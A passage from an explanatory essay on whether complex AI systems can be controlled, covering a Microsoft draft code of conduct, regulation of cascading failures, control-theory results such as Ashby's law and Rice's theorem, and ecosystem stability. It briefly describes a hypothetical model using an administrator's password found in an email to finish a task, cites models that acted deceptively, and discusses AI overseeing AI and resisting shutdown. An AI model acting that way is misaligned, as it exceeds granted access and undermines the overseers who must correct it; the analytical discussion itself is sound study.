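Real copies would be doing different jobs, so they wouldn't all fail at once, but their failures may still be connected. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that a minor defect in a widely used model can spread to everything built on it. They cite research in which models that wrote insecure code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively. Copying also has an advantage, because a developer who finds a fault can correct every copy, which nobody can do with a million people. If the copies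 kept learning and became different from each other, they would be less likely to fail together, but one correction might no longer work for all of them.

Greater ability is a harder problem for Minai's standard, which measures how often an agent behaves acceptably but not how much harm it does the rest of the time. An AI that adjusts a national power grid once a second might choose acceptably 999,999 times in a million. That would ordinarily count as "almost always", but if each bad choice blacked out the country, there would be a blackout about every twelve days.

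People can be fairly tolerant of one another because the harm one person does is usually limited and others of similar ability can step in. Neither may be true of an agent that can outthink everyone around it. Minai concedes that if AGI agents become significantly more intelligent than people, we may be no more able to constrain their attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours. His comparison with trained animals therefore works best for agents that are no more capable than the people around them.

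### Policies for connected systems

Kolt and colleagues ask what governments can do about AI that they can't predict. Like Steinhardt, they regard AI systems as complex systems, and they include the development process and the surrounding society in their analysis. They worry that new abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, and that failures can cascade from one network to another. A power cut, for example, can take down internet connections, which can cause more power cuts. Such cascades are rare, but a single one can do enormous damage.

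Safety rules for a single product, such as a toaster, mostly require it to be safe in foreseeable use, which an inspector can check by testing one. Much of the danger from an AI system depends on what it is connected to. An AI that runs a wastewater plant could release untreated sewage if it malfunctioned. If AI also ran the water supply that cools the data centres it depends on, one failure could spread much further. Kolt and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, because people may not foresee a cascade of failures until it has begun.

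Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act early, and on less evidence than usual. A lockdown does the most good before a disease has spread, so waiting for better evidence can make it less useful. Similarly, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, instead of waiting for a full study. They call this "satisficing", Simon's word for accepting what is good enough. They apply it to the regulator's evidence, whereas Minai applies it to the AI's behaviour.

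Whether early action is worthwhile depends on how the harm grows. Suppose testers warn of a fault in a trading program which, if real, has already cost ten firms $100,000 each. Only one such warning in a hundred is right. Regulators can either order extra checks now, at a total cost of $1 million, and stop the fault from reaching more firms, or spend ten weeks finding out whether it is real.

| | Number of firms doubles every week | Number of firms grows by ten every week |
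|---|---|---|
| Firms with losses after ten weeks, if the warning is right | 10,240 | 110 |
| Extra damage from waiting, if the warning is right | about $1 billion | $10 million |
| Average extra damage per warning, right or wrong | about $10 million | $100,000 |
| Cost of acting now | $1 million | $1 million |

Regulators should act at once if the harm doubles every week, even though 99 warnings in 100 are false, but they should wait if it grows by a fixed amount each week. They therefore need some idea of how the harm would spread, even if they don't know exactly what will go wrong. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI connects to other systems, and leave the details to future work. They also argue that losses from delay multiply, while losses from early action often just add up. That is less certain for a technology that helps people invent other things, because holding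 it back may delay those inventions too.

Regulators who act early will sometimes be wrong, so Kolt and colleagues also want rules that change as evidence comes in. They prefer broad standards to detailed rules that try to anticipate every case. The AI Act already provides for monitoring, incident reports and some amendments, but they find it unclear what evidence would justify adding a system to its high-risk list or removing one. They also accept that people can't check every decision of a widely used system, so AI may have to help oversee other AI. This brings back the problem of copies, because an overseer closely related to the model it checks may miss the same faults.

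### Matching control to the job

If the trade-off is a matter of degree, designers can choose a different balance for each job, as Kelly advised with clockwork and swarms. An AI that suggests names for a bakery can be given a lot of freedom, because the baker can ignore the bad ones. An AI that sets drug doses in a hospital should have much less freedom, even if that makes it slower. Designers have to consider how much harm a failure could do, whether anyone could undo the harm, and how far it could spread. Kolt and colleagues expect less severe risks where an AI has few connections to other systems, so removing a connection may sometimes help as much as improving the model.

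The bakery and the hospital may well use the same model, but they can give it different powers. If the model only proposes doses and a pharmacist approves them, the hospital loses some speed but still benefits from the model's knowledge of medicine. This works as long as the pharmacist can recognise a bad dose. If she has to approve 500 a day and nearly all are correct, she may stop looking closely, and the hospital will have given up speed without gaining much control.

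### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house MAI models. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) describes the code's overriding objective as keeping humans in meaningful control of AI. IT-Online's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) reports that Microsoft puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence and unchecked autonomy.

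The trade-off is clearest in the clause of Microsoft's code of conduct that requires an MAI model to fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code (Hennis, *Microsoft’s AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, 2026). According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the code treats every violation as a failure in response to the concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to finish a job.

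For example, a company might ask a model to move its customer records to a new system overnight. Partway through, the model reaches a folder it has no permission to open, but it has seen an administrator's password in an old email. A model optimizing only for the task would use the password. Under the draft code, the model should leave the job unfinished, and half the records would still be in the old system the next morning.

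Other clauses have similar drawbacks. Hennis reports that a model working on its own can't continue past an agreed stopping condition without new authorisation. A model should also have no more access to a computer system than it needs. The draft's ban on helping with cyberattacks includes exploit code, which takes advantage of security flaws. That could hinder a company that wants to attack its own systems to find the weak points before criminals do.

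Unlike bounded alignment, the draft makes a few rules absolute, above all that models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown. This is closer to Buchli and Santini's advice to fix a few variables and leave the others free. Minai thinks that adding kill switches to AGI agents would be futile and counterproductive, but he has in mind agents that operate independently in the world, and a company can more easily switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Microsoft also sets the same red lines for every job, so the bakery can't relax them, though companies that deploy a model can add their own policies, which rank below the code.

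So far the draft only states what Microsoft intends to give up. The company wasn't using it to train models at the time of publication, and planned a revised version for late 2026 to guide development from 2027. Microsoft calls the draft a "north star" and doesn't guarantee that its present models behave this way. Hennis notes that the draft doesn't cover other models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them, so a customer who finds an MAI model too cautious may be able to get a less restricted one from Microsoft. A model can also only choose to fail if it recognises that success would break the rules.

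### If one failure is final

Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct predicts that superintelligent AI will surpass people at most tasks within a decade, which would raise the stakes, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). Yampolskiy rejects the idea of partial safety because behaviour that is almost always acceptable may not be enough if one exception could have permanent consequences.

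The strength of this objection depends on whether the risk falls over time. If partial control left a 1% chance each year of a disaster from which people could never recover, the chance of one within a century would be about 63%. If people learned enough to halve the yearly risk every ten years, the total chance would never exceed about 18%. That is still a terrible gamble, but the difference makes partial control much easier to defend as a temporary stage than as a permanent arrangement.

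Minai gives a reason to expect the risk to rise instead. He thinks even an agent with fairly modest performance attributes might be able to improve itself repeatedly, in which case the balance its makers chose wouldn't last. He concludes that people must either live with the risk or hope that true AGI never arrives. They could also build systems that lack some of the thirteen attributes, but Minai rules this out because he thinks such systems would be worse than useless, which is the weakest part of his argument.

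### If full direction is possible

Anyone who shares Belrose and Pope's confidence in training will think Minai asks for too little. People expect much more of a car's brakes than of a well-trained horse. Developers' access to an AI might similarly let them make it more reliable than any person. If so, a company that treats human behaviour as the upper limit may excuse faults it could have fixed.

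Insisting on full control may also sacrifice capability for little benefit. If better training enabled a model to distinguish a company testing its own defences from a criminal, banning all exploit code would hinder the company and add little protection.

Minai could reply, as Byrnes did, that powerful AI will keep learning after it is tested. Developers might avoid this by allowing only tested updates. Those who don't know how much control is possible can still use bounded alignment as a minimum for low-stakes work, and investigate each exception as a fault they may be able to fix.

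## What the no-free-lunch and control theorems prove

Minai and Yampolskiy both think that full control of an AGI is impossible in principle. A proof that control must fall as complexity rises could settle the matter. People in this debate often cite theorems about search, regulation and computation, but none of those below proves this. Several set firm limits on control, but those limits depend on things like how many different disturbances a controller faces, how fast errors grow and how much the controller can observe. Both simple and complex systems may be demanding in these ways.

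### Eight small problems

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Each "problem" assigns a value to every option in a set, and the searcher can learn an option's value only by trying it.

A small example shows why. Three boxes, *a*, *b* and *c*, each contain either a prize (1) or nothing (0), and *f*(*a*) is what box *a* contains. There are eight possible arrangements, from 000 to 111. Someone opens one box at a time and wants to find a prize quickly. Whichever box she opens first, it contains a prize in four of the eight arrangements. If it is empty, four arrangements remain, and each unopened box contains a prize in two of them. So after two boxes she will have found a prize in six of the eight arrangements, whatever order she chose. She can't improve on this by reacting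 to what she finds, because each unopened box contains a prize in half of the arrangements still possible.

Now suppose she learns that *f*(*b*) is at least *f*(*a*), meaning that box *b* has a prize whenever box *a* does. This rules out 100 and 101. The table gives the number of arrangements in which she has found a prize.

| Order | All eight, after one box | All eight, after two boxes | Remaining six, after one box | Remaining six, after two boxes |
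|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The plans no longer tie, and the best one is to open *b* and then *c*. Someone who had the rule backwards and opened *a* first would find a prize there in only two of the six arrangements, which is worse than picking a box at random.

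The theorem assumes a finite number of options and values, gives every assignment of values equal weight, and counts the options tried rather than the computing time. Wolpert and Macready point out that, under these conditions, a method that always moves downhill is as good at finding the highest point as one that always moves uphill. They also proved a version for problems that change during the search, again by averaging over all the ways the problem could change.

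### One system is not an average

People who design a controller usually know something about the system. Suppose a heater has 20 settings and its owner wants the lowest one that keeps the room warm. There are 1,048,576 ways to label 20 settings "warm" or "cold", but only 21 are possible for a heater because a higher setting never makes the room colder. The owner can therefore find the right setting in at most five tries by starting near the middle and halving the remaining range each time.

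Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, also argues that the no-free-lunch theorem would matter in practice only if people's problems came at random from the set of all possible problems. The AI researcher François Chollet had used the theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply argues that human brains work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth. It adds that they would fail in a universe where the future had no describable relation to the past, but that nobody has to build an AI for such a universe.

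Averaged over all possible problems, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, every method performs equally well, from random guessing to the most elaborate. If this average showed that people can't direct an AGI, it would also show that the AGI solves problems no better than random guessing, in which case it wouldn't be an AGI.

Gyges finds a similar reliance on random draws in some arguments that AI will almost certainly be hostile because very few possible minds have goals that suit people. Gyges compares these to the creationist argument that proteins can't have evolved because nearly all sequences of amino acids are useless. Evolution modifies proteins that already work, and developers similarly start from human data and earlier AI systems. This is a good reply to arguments that only count possible minds, but it doesn't answer Sam Marks's worry about an AI that wants its thumbs-up button pressed,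 because ordinary training might well produce one. Developers know a lot about the systems they train, but like the person who opened box *a* first, they can still be wrong about what the structure implies.

### The dispute over superhuman AI

No-free-lunch reasoning, the looser idea that every gain brings some loss, played a larger part than the theorem itself in a dispute that began in 2017. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), an essay for *Wired*, argued that superhuman AI is a myth. The version on Kelly's website, The Technium, is titled *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* and appeals to an engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension of a design. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could, but its mind is weaker in other ways. Kelly concluded that a mind that tries to do everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist.

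The neuroscientist Erik Hoel expanded on this a few months later in a post now on The Intrinsic Perspective as *superintelligence is a free lunch*. He cited Wolpert and Macready but did not rely on their proof, because it covers all possible problems regardless of how likely each one is. He proposed a broader "No Free Lunch principle" that would also cover evolution and engineering. He thought no organism could withstand heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a hardy microscopic animal) and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. Similarly, no single brain could do all of the following: play Go perfectly, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination. He expected specialised AIs to outcompete general ones.

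Both arguments set the bar too high. A mind doesn't have to be the best possible at everything to be better than people at most things. One of Hoel's readers observed that people beat lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that the speed of light limits every machine but still allows machines much faster than a person. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* adds that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which is the opposite of what Hoel's principle would predict. It also lists limits that are purely biological, including the width of the birth canal, the energy that brains use, and the misfiring of neurons much smaller than ours. A computer could also switch between ways of thinking to suit the task, so some of its trade-offs would be temporary. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from Princeton University's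 CITP, likewise argues that Kelly's case is unconvincing and predicts that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours.

Hoel later conceded that single AI agents had become good at many tasks. By then he expected human-level general AI in his lifetime, though he still thought true superintelligence impossible. This is a large concession, because the failure of generalists was the easiest part of his principle to test.

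The dispute is about how capable AI can become. Even if Kelly and Hoel were right about that, AI wouldn't necessarily be hard to direct, and it might even be easier. One commenter on the "organic lunches" post suggested that if intelligence needs many specialised parts, AI will improve gradually as developers improve one part after another. People would then have more time to notice and correct mistakes.

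### Eight disturbances and four responses

The physicist Seth Lloyd comes closer to a real link between complexity and control. In *Learning How to Control Complex Systems*, he suggests that some problems have an intrinsic complexity that the process of solving them must share. Ashby's law of requisite variety makes part of this idea precise.

Suppose an unheated greenhouse would be too cold at night by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, and its heater can add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. The gardener knows how cold the night will be and chooses the best setting.

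| Degrees too cold without heating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees added | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Degrees still too cold | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

She ends up with two different temperatures, and no choice of settings can reduce this to one. At any fixed heater setting, the eight kinds of night give eight different temperatures, so each setting can produce a particular temperature on only one kind of night. Four settings can produce it on at most four kinds, and the others must end up at some other temperature.

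Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, proves that if there are *r* disturbances and *c* responses, and each disturbance leads to a different outcome under any fixed response, then at least *r*/*c* different outcomes will occur. With 8 disturbances and 4 responses, the minimum is 8/4 = 2.

The minimum can be lower when the condition fails. Suppose the gardener insulates the greenhouse so well that the eight kinds of night fall into four pairs, with both nights in a pair having the same effect indoors. Each setting can now produce the same temperature on two kinds of night, so the minimum falls to 8/(4 × 2) = 1, and a heater with the right four settings could keep the temperature constant. Ashby compares a fencer, who needs a different parry for each attack, with a tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of blow to almost nothing. The gardener's goal matters too. If her tomatoes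 can tolerate being a degree too cold, she already has full control of what she cares about.

People disagree about how important the law is. Dewhurst's *The Status of Requisite Variety* (1991) calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as a general truth may overlook other ways of controlling a system. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* describes it as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. These views conflict less than they seem to. Ashby wrote that the law does not depend on experiment, because it is about how entries can be arranged in a table. It is therefore certain wherever its conditions hold, but someone still has to check whether they hold for a particular greenhouse or AI.

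### Many parts, few disturbances

Ashby thought large systems are usually hard to regulate because of the variety of disturbances, not size itself. That variety tends to increase with size because each extra part may start in an unknown state or be open to outside influences.

The number of responses a controller needs doesn't always increase with the number of parts in a system. If ten greenhouses each face eight possible levels of cold, there are more than a billion combinations. But if they stand side by side in the same weather, only eight of those combinations happen, and the same instruction can go to all ten heaters. Ashby called such a restriction a constraint, and thought that discovering one could make an impossible task possible. So Ashby's law doesn't imply that people need billions of responses to control an AGI with billions of parts. To work out how many they need, they would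 have to know how many different things could go wrong that matter to them and call for different remedies.

If the disturbances are independent, the limit is firm. Ashby wrote that a regulator of fixed capacity can control only so much, however its parts are rearranged. An ecologist, for example, might have to choose between controlling viral infections and bacterial ones. This gives the case for partial control some mathematical support, but only where the controller's capacity can't grow. In the greenhouse, a heater with eight settings would remove the problem, even though it is more complex than one with four.

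### Does a controller need a model?

A heater with enough settings is no use to someone who doesn't know which one to pick. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that a regulator needs a model of whatever it regulates. Their claim seems to imply that people would have to understand an AGI in depth to direct it.

Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary, which is zero if the same thing happens every time. They proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always makes the same response to the same state of the system. If a regulator sometimes made different responses to one state and got different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy by favouring the response that led to the more common outcome. If the responses all gave the same outcome, it could drop all but one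 and be simpler. Conant and Ashby call such a fixed rule from states to responses a model.

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves much less than its title suggests. For example, a gardener runs a greenhouse where every day is either hot or cold, and she can open the vents or turn on the heater. The plants thrive if she opens the vents on hot days and turns on the heater on cold ones, and otherwise they die. Following this rule always produces healthy plants, and doing the opposite always produces dead ones. The outcome never varies in either case, so its entropy is zero and the theorem treats both rules as equally successful. If she can also cut off the water, which kills the plants in any weather, then always doing that gives zero entropy too. That rule ignores the weather, but it is still a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition.

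Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful without being models of the system, although they would be needlessly complicated. The theorem therefore doesn't show that directing an AGI takes a detailed understanding of it. A controller has to tell states apart only when they need different responses, so it can treat millions of states alike if one response suits them all.

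More usefully, the same paper explains that a regulator that responds only to errors can never prevent all of them. If a cow relied only on a sensor in its brain that measured blood temperature, its blood would have to cool before it responded. In fact, its skin detects cold air and the cow starts producing more heat in advance. Waiting for errors is tolerable for a thermostat, but not if the first error is irreversible, as Yampolskiy fears it could be with a superintelligence. People would have to detect the causes of such an error early enough to prevent it.

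### How much information control takes

Detecting causes takes information, and Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much control each bit of information can provide. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their result is

Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> ≤ Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> + *I*.

Here Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> is how much a controller that observes the system can reduce the entropy of the system's state, Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> is the most it could reduce that entropy without observing anything, and *I* is the number of bits it gathers. Each bit gathered therefore lets the controller reduce the entropy by at most one extra bit.

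For example, a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, so its entropy is one bit. A player who wants heads can either leave the coin alone or turn it over. Without looking, she can't improve her chances, so Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> is zero. Looking gives her one bit of information, which lets her get heads every time. But if she had a magnet that always pulled the coin heads up, she wouldn't need to look. The amount of information needed for control therefore depends on the available actions as well as on the system.

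When errors keep growing, the controller has to keep gathering information. In the earlier example, the broom's tilt doubled every second, and so did any uncertainty about it. Each doubling adds one bit of uncertainty, so the person balancing the broom must gain at least one bit of information a second, just enough to know which way it is leaning. Touchette and Lloyd derive a similar requirement for a chaotic system. If even the best available adjustment leaves errors growing by an average factor of 2<sup>*λ*</sup> at each step, the controller must gather at least *λ* bits per step.

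Balancing ten separate brooms would take at least ten bits a second, but balancing ten brooms tied together would take only one. Keeping ten thousand marbles at the bottom of a bowl would take none, because they roll there without any control. The bit rate needed for control therefore rises with the number of errors that grow independently, which doesn't necessarily rise with the number of parts.

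Touchette and Lloyd point out that limiting a system's entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient, since the system also has to end up in the right state. In their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, they leave systems of many interacting components, and controllers that learn and adapt, to future work. These cases matter most for ecosystems and AGI.

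### Bode's sensitivity integral

Control engineering has its own kind of no-free-lunch theorem, which the engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945. It applies to feedback, where a controller measures an error and acts to reduce it. The sensitivity *S*(*f*) compares the effect of a disturbance of frequency *f* with and without the controller, so a value of 0.1 means that the controller makes the disturbance ten times weaker. For a linear system that is stable on its own, and whose feedback weakens quickly enough at high frequencies,

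∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> ln |*S*(*f*)| d*f* = 0.

A controller that weakens disturbances at some frequencies must therefore strengthen them at others. For example, headphones that use feedback to make all noise below 100 hertz (cycles per second) ten times weaker contribute 100 × ln 0.1, or about −230, to the integral, so higher frequencies have to contribute about +230. Noise over the next 1,000 hertz becomes about 26% stronger if the headphones spread this evenly across that range, but noise over the next 100 hertz becomes ten times stronger if they can spread it only there.

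Reducing disturbances at some frequencies amplifies others more if the system is unstable. If errors in the uncontrolled system grow in proportion to e<sup>*pt*</sup>, where *t* is time in seconds, the integral equals *p*/2 instead of zero. For the broom, *p* is about 0.69. Suppose the person balancing it makes disturbances below 0.1 hertz ten times weaker and spreads the resulting amplification over the next 1 hertz. Disturbances in that range become 78% stronger, compared with 26% if the broom were stable. Each further independent instability adds its own *p*/2, so extra parts increase the integral only if they bring new instabilities.

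A cleverer controller can't simply escape this. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) explains that the classical analysis covered only a restricted class of controllers, and describes later work that used information theory to find similar limits for any controller that keeps a system stable and can't see the future. That includes controllers that learn, so a superintelligent one would face those limits too. It might still do better by sensing disturbances before they arrive, as the cow does.

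Complexity can also result from control. Doyle and Csete, in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, argue that systems become complex mainly in order to be robust, since much simpler ones could do the same job in ideal conditions. People can make clothes out of paper, a nearly random mat of fibres, but the clothes fall apart in bad weather. Ordinary clothes need fibres spun into yarn, woven into cloth, and sewn into garments. Similarly, the computers in a car's antilock brakes add a great deal of machinery, and the driver notices them mainly because the car doesn't skid. Doyle and Csete add that such systems tend to have hidden weaknesses, which can cause rare but catastrophic failures. Even so, a car with antilock brakes is more complex and easier to control than one without them, so no theorem could show that complexity always reduces control.

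### Can AI assistants supply the missing variety?

If people have too few responses to direct a complex system, machines could supply more. Ashby describes an arrangement in which a person sets the target and a regulator handles the disturbances. The gardener might set a dial to 18 or 20 degrees and let a thermostat choose the heater setting each night. If the thermostat is perfect, she has complete control over the temperature without knowing how cold it was outside, and she needs only as many choices as she has targets.

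Building such a regulator can take little information. In one of Ashby's examples, a laboratory water bath faces three kinds of disturbance: cold draughts, sunshine, and cold objects put into it. If 400 disturbances occur in a year, they can come in 3<sup>400</sup> different sequences, but the designer needs to specify only three responses because the same disturbances keep recurring. People can't prepare an AGI in this way if many of its problems are new. They would have to rely on it to work out good responses for itself.

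Ashby's arrangement also assumes that the regulator obeys. A thermostat can break, but it can't misunderstand its owner or pursue a different goal. If an AI assistant can, its failures become new disturbances that people have to deal with. Suppose an assistant handles a million different situations and can fail in only five ways, each with its own remedy. The person in charge needs five responses and some way to recognise each failure, which is much easier than handling the million situations herself. If the assistant can fail in a million ways that all need different remedies, she is no better off than without it. So AI assistants can supply the missing variety only if their failures are less varied than the problems they solve. Ashby's law shows why this condition matters, but it can't establish whether AGI would meet it.

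Adding a second assistant to watch the first helps if the second is easier to direct, but someone still has to direct it. Ashby saw the same problem in politics, arguing that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, was limited to one man's capacity. On that view, anything beyond that depended on people willing to carry out his orders, and a person directing a million AI assistants would depend on them in the same way.

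### Checking a program in advance

People would want to check an assistant before depending on it, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a completely general test. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

To see why, suppose we had a checker that could determine whether any given program would ever send the message "launch". Take any program *P*, and write a new program that first runs *P* with all its messages blocked and then sends "launch". The new program sends the message if and only if *P* finishes. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether any given program finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs, so the checker can't exist.

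The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program. A program that adds two numbers, prints the answer and stops will never send "launch". Developers can also use a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 programs are safe and the checker can prove this for 600 of them. The developers lose 300 safe programs, but they never run a dangerous one. A better checker would reduce this trade-off between capability and assurance. Yampolskiy's use of the theorem therefore depends on his assumption that the first AGI will be an arbitrary program that nobody designed for checking.

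Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a language model choosing its next word. The model reads a text of limited length and always finishes, so in principle someone could test it on every possible text. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10<sup>4,699</sup> texts of 1,000 words, which is far too many to test. A proof about such a model would therefore have to use some structure in the model that covers many texts at once. It would also need a definition of "harmful" precise enough to check, which may be harder to produce than the proof.

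A short program with a loop may be much harder to check than a program with a million lines that each print one word, so length doesn't determine difficulty. Rice's theorem, like computational irreducibility, limits only what people can know before a program runs. They can still watch the program as it runs and block a message it tries to send.

### Working out what people want

Even an assistant that passes every check needs a goal, and nobody can list everything they care about. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that an AI can't work out what people care about from their behaviour alone.

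Behaviour depends both on what someone wants and on how they act on it. The chess program with a minus sign in front of its score plays to lose. If the programmer also makes it choose the lowest-scoring moves instead of the highest-scoring ones, the two changes cancel out and it plays to win again. Someone who sees only its moves can't tell whether its goal is to win and it picks the best moves for that goal, or its goal is to lose and it picks the worst.

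Human behavior is ambiguous in the same way. A man who eats cake every evening may want cake and be good at getting what he wants. He may want to avoid cake but always do the opposite of what he wants, or he may have no preference and act from habit. All three explanations predict that he will eat cake tomorrow, so watching him for longer won't show which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that having the AI choose the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd explanations are very simple. Describing a man who always acts against his wishes takes hardly more words than describing one who always acts on them. The truth may be that the man wants to lose weight, enjoys cake, and has less willpower when he is tired, which is more complicated than either description.

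The proof applies only if the AI assumes nothing about how people's actions relate to their wishes. People constantly make such assumptions about one another. For example, they take regret as a sign that someone made a mistake, and they usually believe a friend who says he is trying to lose weight. An AI that shared these assumptions could learn a lot from behaviour, but its developers would have to supply them or make sure it had learned them from human writing. An AI that instead treated every purchase as proof of a wish would keep offering the man cake. This problem arises even with a single choice between cake and fruit, so making the AI simpler wouldn't remove it.

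## What happened when people tried to direct ecosystems

The theorems don't establish how hard any real system is to direct, but people have learned this about some ecosystems by trying. Sewage works clean water using thousands of kinds of microbes that nobody has fully catalogued, and a tiny wasp introduced to control mealybugs saved cassava crops across much of Africa. But the cane toads brought to Australia to control beetles became pests themselves and are still there. The first two cases suggest that complexity doesn't always make ecosystems hard to direct.

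### May's condition

In 1972 the theoretical biologist Robert May showed that in a simple mathematical model, complexity makes ecosystems less stable. Many ecologists had believed the opposite, reasoning that if one species disappeared from a rich food web, the others would have plenty of ways to adjust. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes May's paper as "something of a polemic" against this older view.

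May imagined *S* species in equilibrium, with every population constant. After a small disturbance, each species on its own would return to equilibrium at a rate that he set to 1. He then let the species affect one another at random. Each possible effect of one species on another exists with probability *C*, the connectance, and it may be helpful or harmful, with a typical strength of *σ*. When *S* is large, the equilibrium is almost certainly stable if

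*σ*√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left-hand side is greater than 1.

Suppose *σ* is 0.3 and *C* is 0.1. In a web of 100 species, about ten others affect each species. Random pushes partly cancel, so ten pushes of strength 0.3 typically add up to 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, instead of 3. That is slightly weaker than the species' own pull back towards equilibrium, which has strength 1, so disturbances die away. In a web of 200 species, about 20 others affect each one. The total is then 0.3 × √20, or about 1.34, so a small disturbance grows. The threshold between the two outcomes is about 111 species.

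Real food webs aren't random, and May knew that their structure could matter. In one set of models with 12 species, hardly any were stable when links could join any two species, but 35% were stable when the same number of links joined species only within three separate groups of four. This grouping is an extreme form of Simon's near-decomposability, with no links between the groups.

Stability also depends on how species interact. *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011) compares random webs with webs in which every interaction is between a predator and its prey. With a strength of 0.5 and a connectance of 0.1, the random web loses its stability at 40 species and the predator–prey web at 304. In May's example, with a strength of 0.3, the same formula gives a limit of about 841 species for a predator–prey web, compared with 111 for a random one. Predators and prey stabilise each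 other because extra rabbits feed extra foxes, which then eat the extra rabbits. When two species help each other, an increase in one increases the other, which increases the first again. However, the published version of *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* reports that giving predator–prey webs a more realistic food-web structure makes them less likely to be stable.

May's model also assumes that all the species can coexist. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016) argues that ecologists have neglected this condition, and recalls a simulation study in which stability increased with the number of species once systems that didn't meet the condition were excluded. The ecologist Stuart Pimm told Kelly something similar for *Out of Control*. Complex model ecosystems assembled at random fell apart, but if he kept adding species and letting the mixture collapse, he eventually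 got one that lasted. A rainforest is the result of a very long process of this kind, so May's random webs are a poor guide to whether it is stable. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) values May's result mainly because it directed attention to the structures that keep real ecosystems stable.

### Stable ecosystems can be stubborn

Even if large ecosystems were unstable, people might still be able to direct them. May's condition is about whether a system returns to its equilibrium when nobody intervenes. A broom balanced on a still hand will fall, but the person holding it can keep it upright by moving their hand.

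Stability can make an ecosystem harder to direct. Kelly describes what happens to an abandoned farm field in Michigan. Weeds take over, then shrubs, then pines, and after about a century the land is a forest of beech and maple. Swamps and sand dunes in the region begin with different plants but end as much the same forest. An owner who wants a hardwood forest only has to fence the land and wait, but an owner who wants a meadow has to mow every year for as long as she owns it, because the land keeps returning to forest. The species and the stability are the same in both cases, so the difference in effort comes from whether the owner wants the state that the land already tends toward.

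### How many species would someone have to push?

In the 2000s and 2010s, network scientists tried to measure how easily a network can be directed. In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási asked how many parts of a network a person would have to push directly to bring the whole network into any chosen state. They called these parts driver nodes.

In a chain like the row of five lamps, one driver is enough. But suppose one part, *A*, affects two others, *B* and *C*, and neither changes unless something pushes it. *B* and *C* then move together in fixed proportion whatever the controller does to *A*, so she needs a second input to set them separately. If *A* affects ten such parts instead of two, she needs ten inputs, one for *A* and one for each of nine of the others.

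Networks with many evenly spread connections need few drivers, while sparse networks with a few well-connected hubs need the most. More connections therefore make a network easier to control by this measure, although they make May's ecosystems less stable. If complexity means more interactions, the two theories have opposite implications for whether it makes ecosystems harder to manage.

In *Human impacts on minimum subsets of species critical for maintaining ecosystem structure*, Isbell and Loreau (2013) applied the method to six marine food webs. They found 10 drivers among 38 groups of species in the Adriatic Sea and 17 among 80 on an Atlantic shelf. In one version of the Adriatic web, fishing already affected all 10 drivers directly. Isbell and Loreau thought people were unlikely ever to steer the web on purpose, but might be rearranging all of it by accident.

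### One driver, in theory

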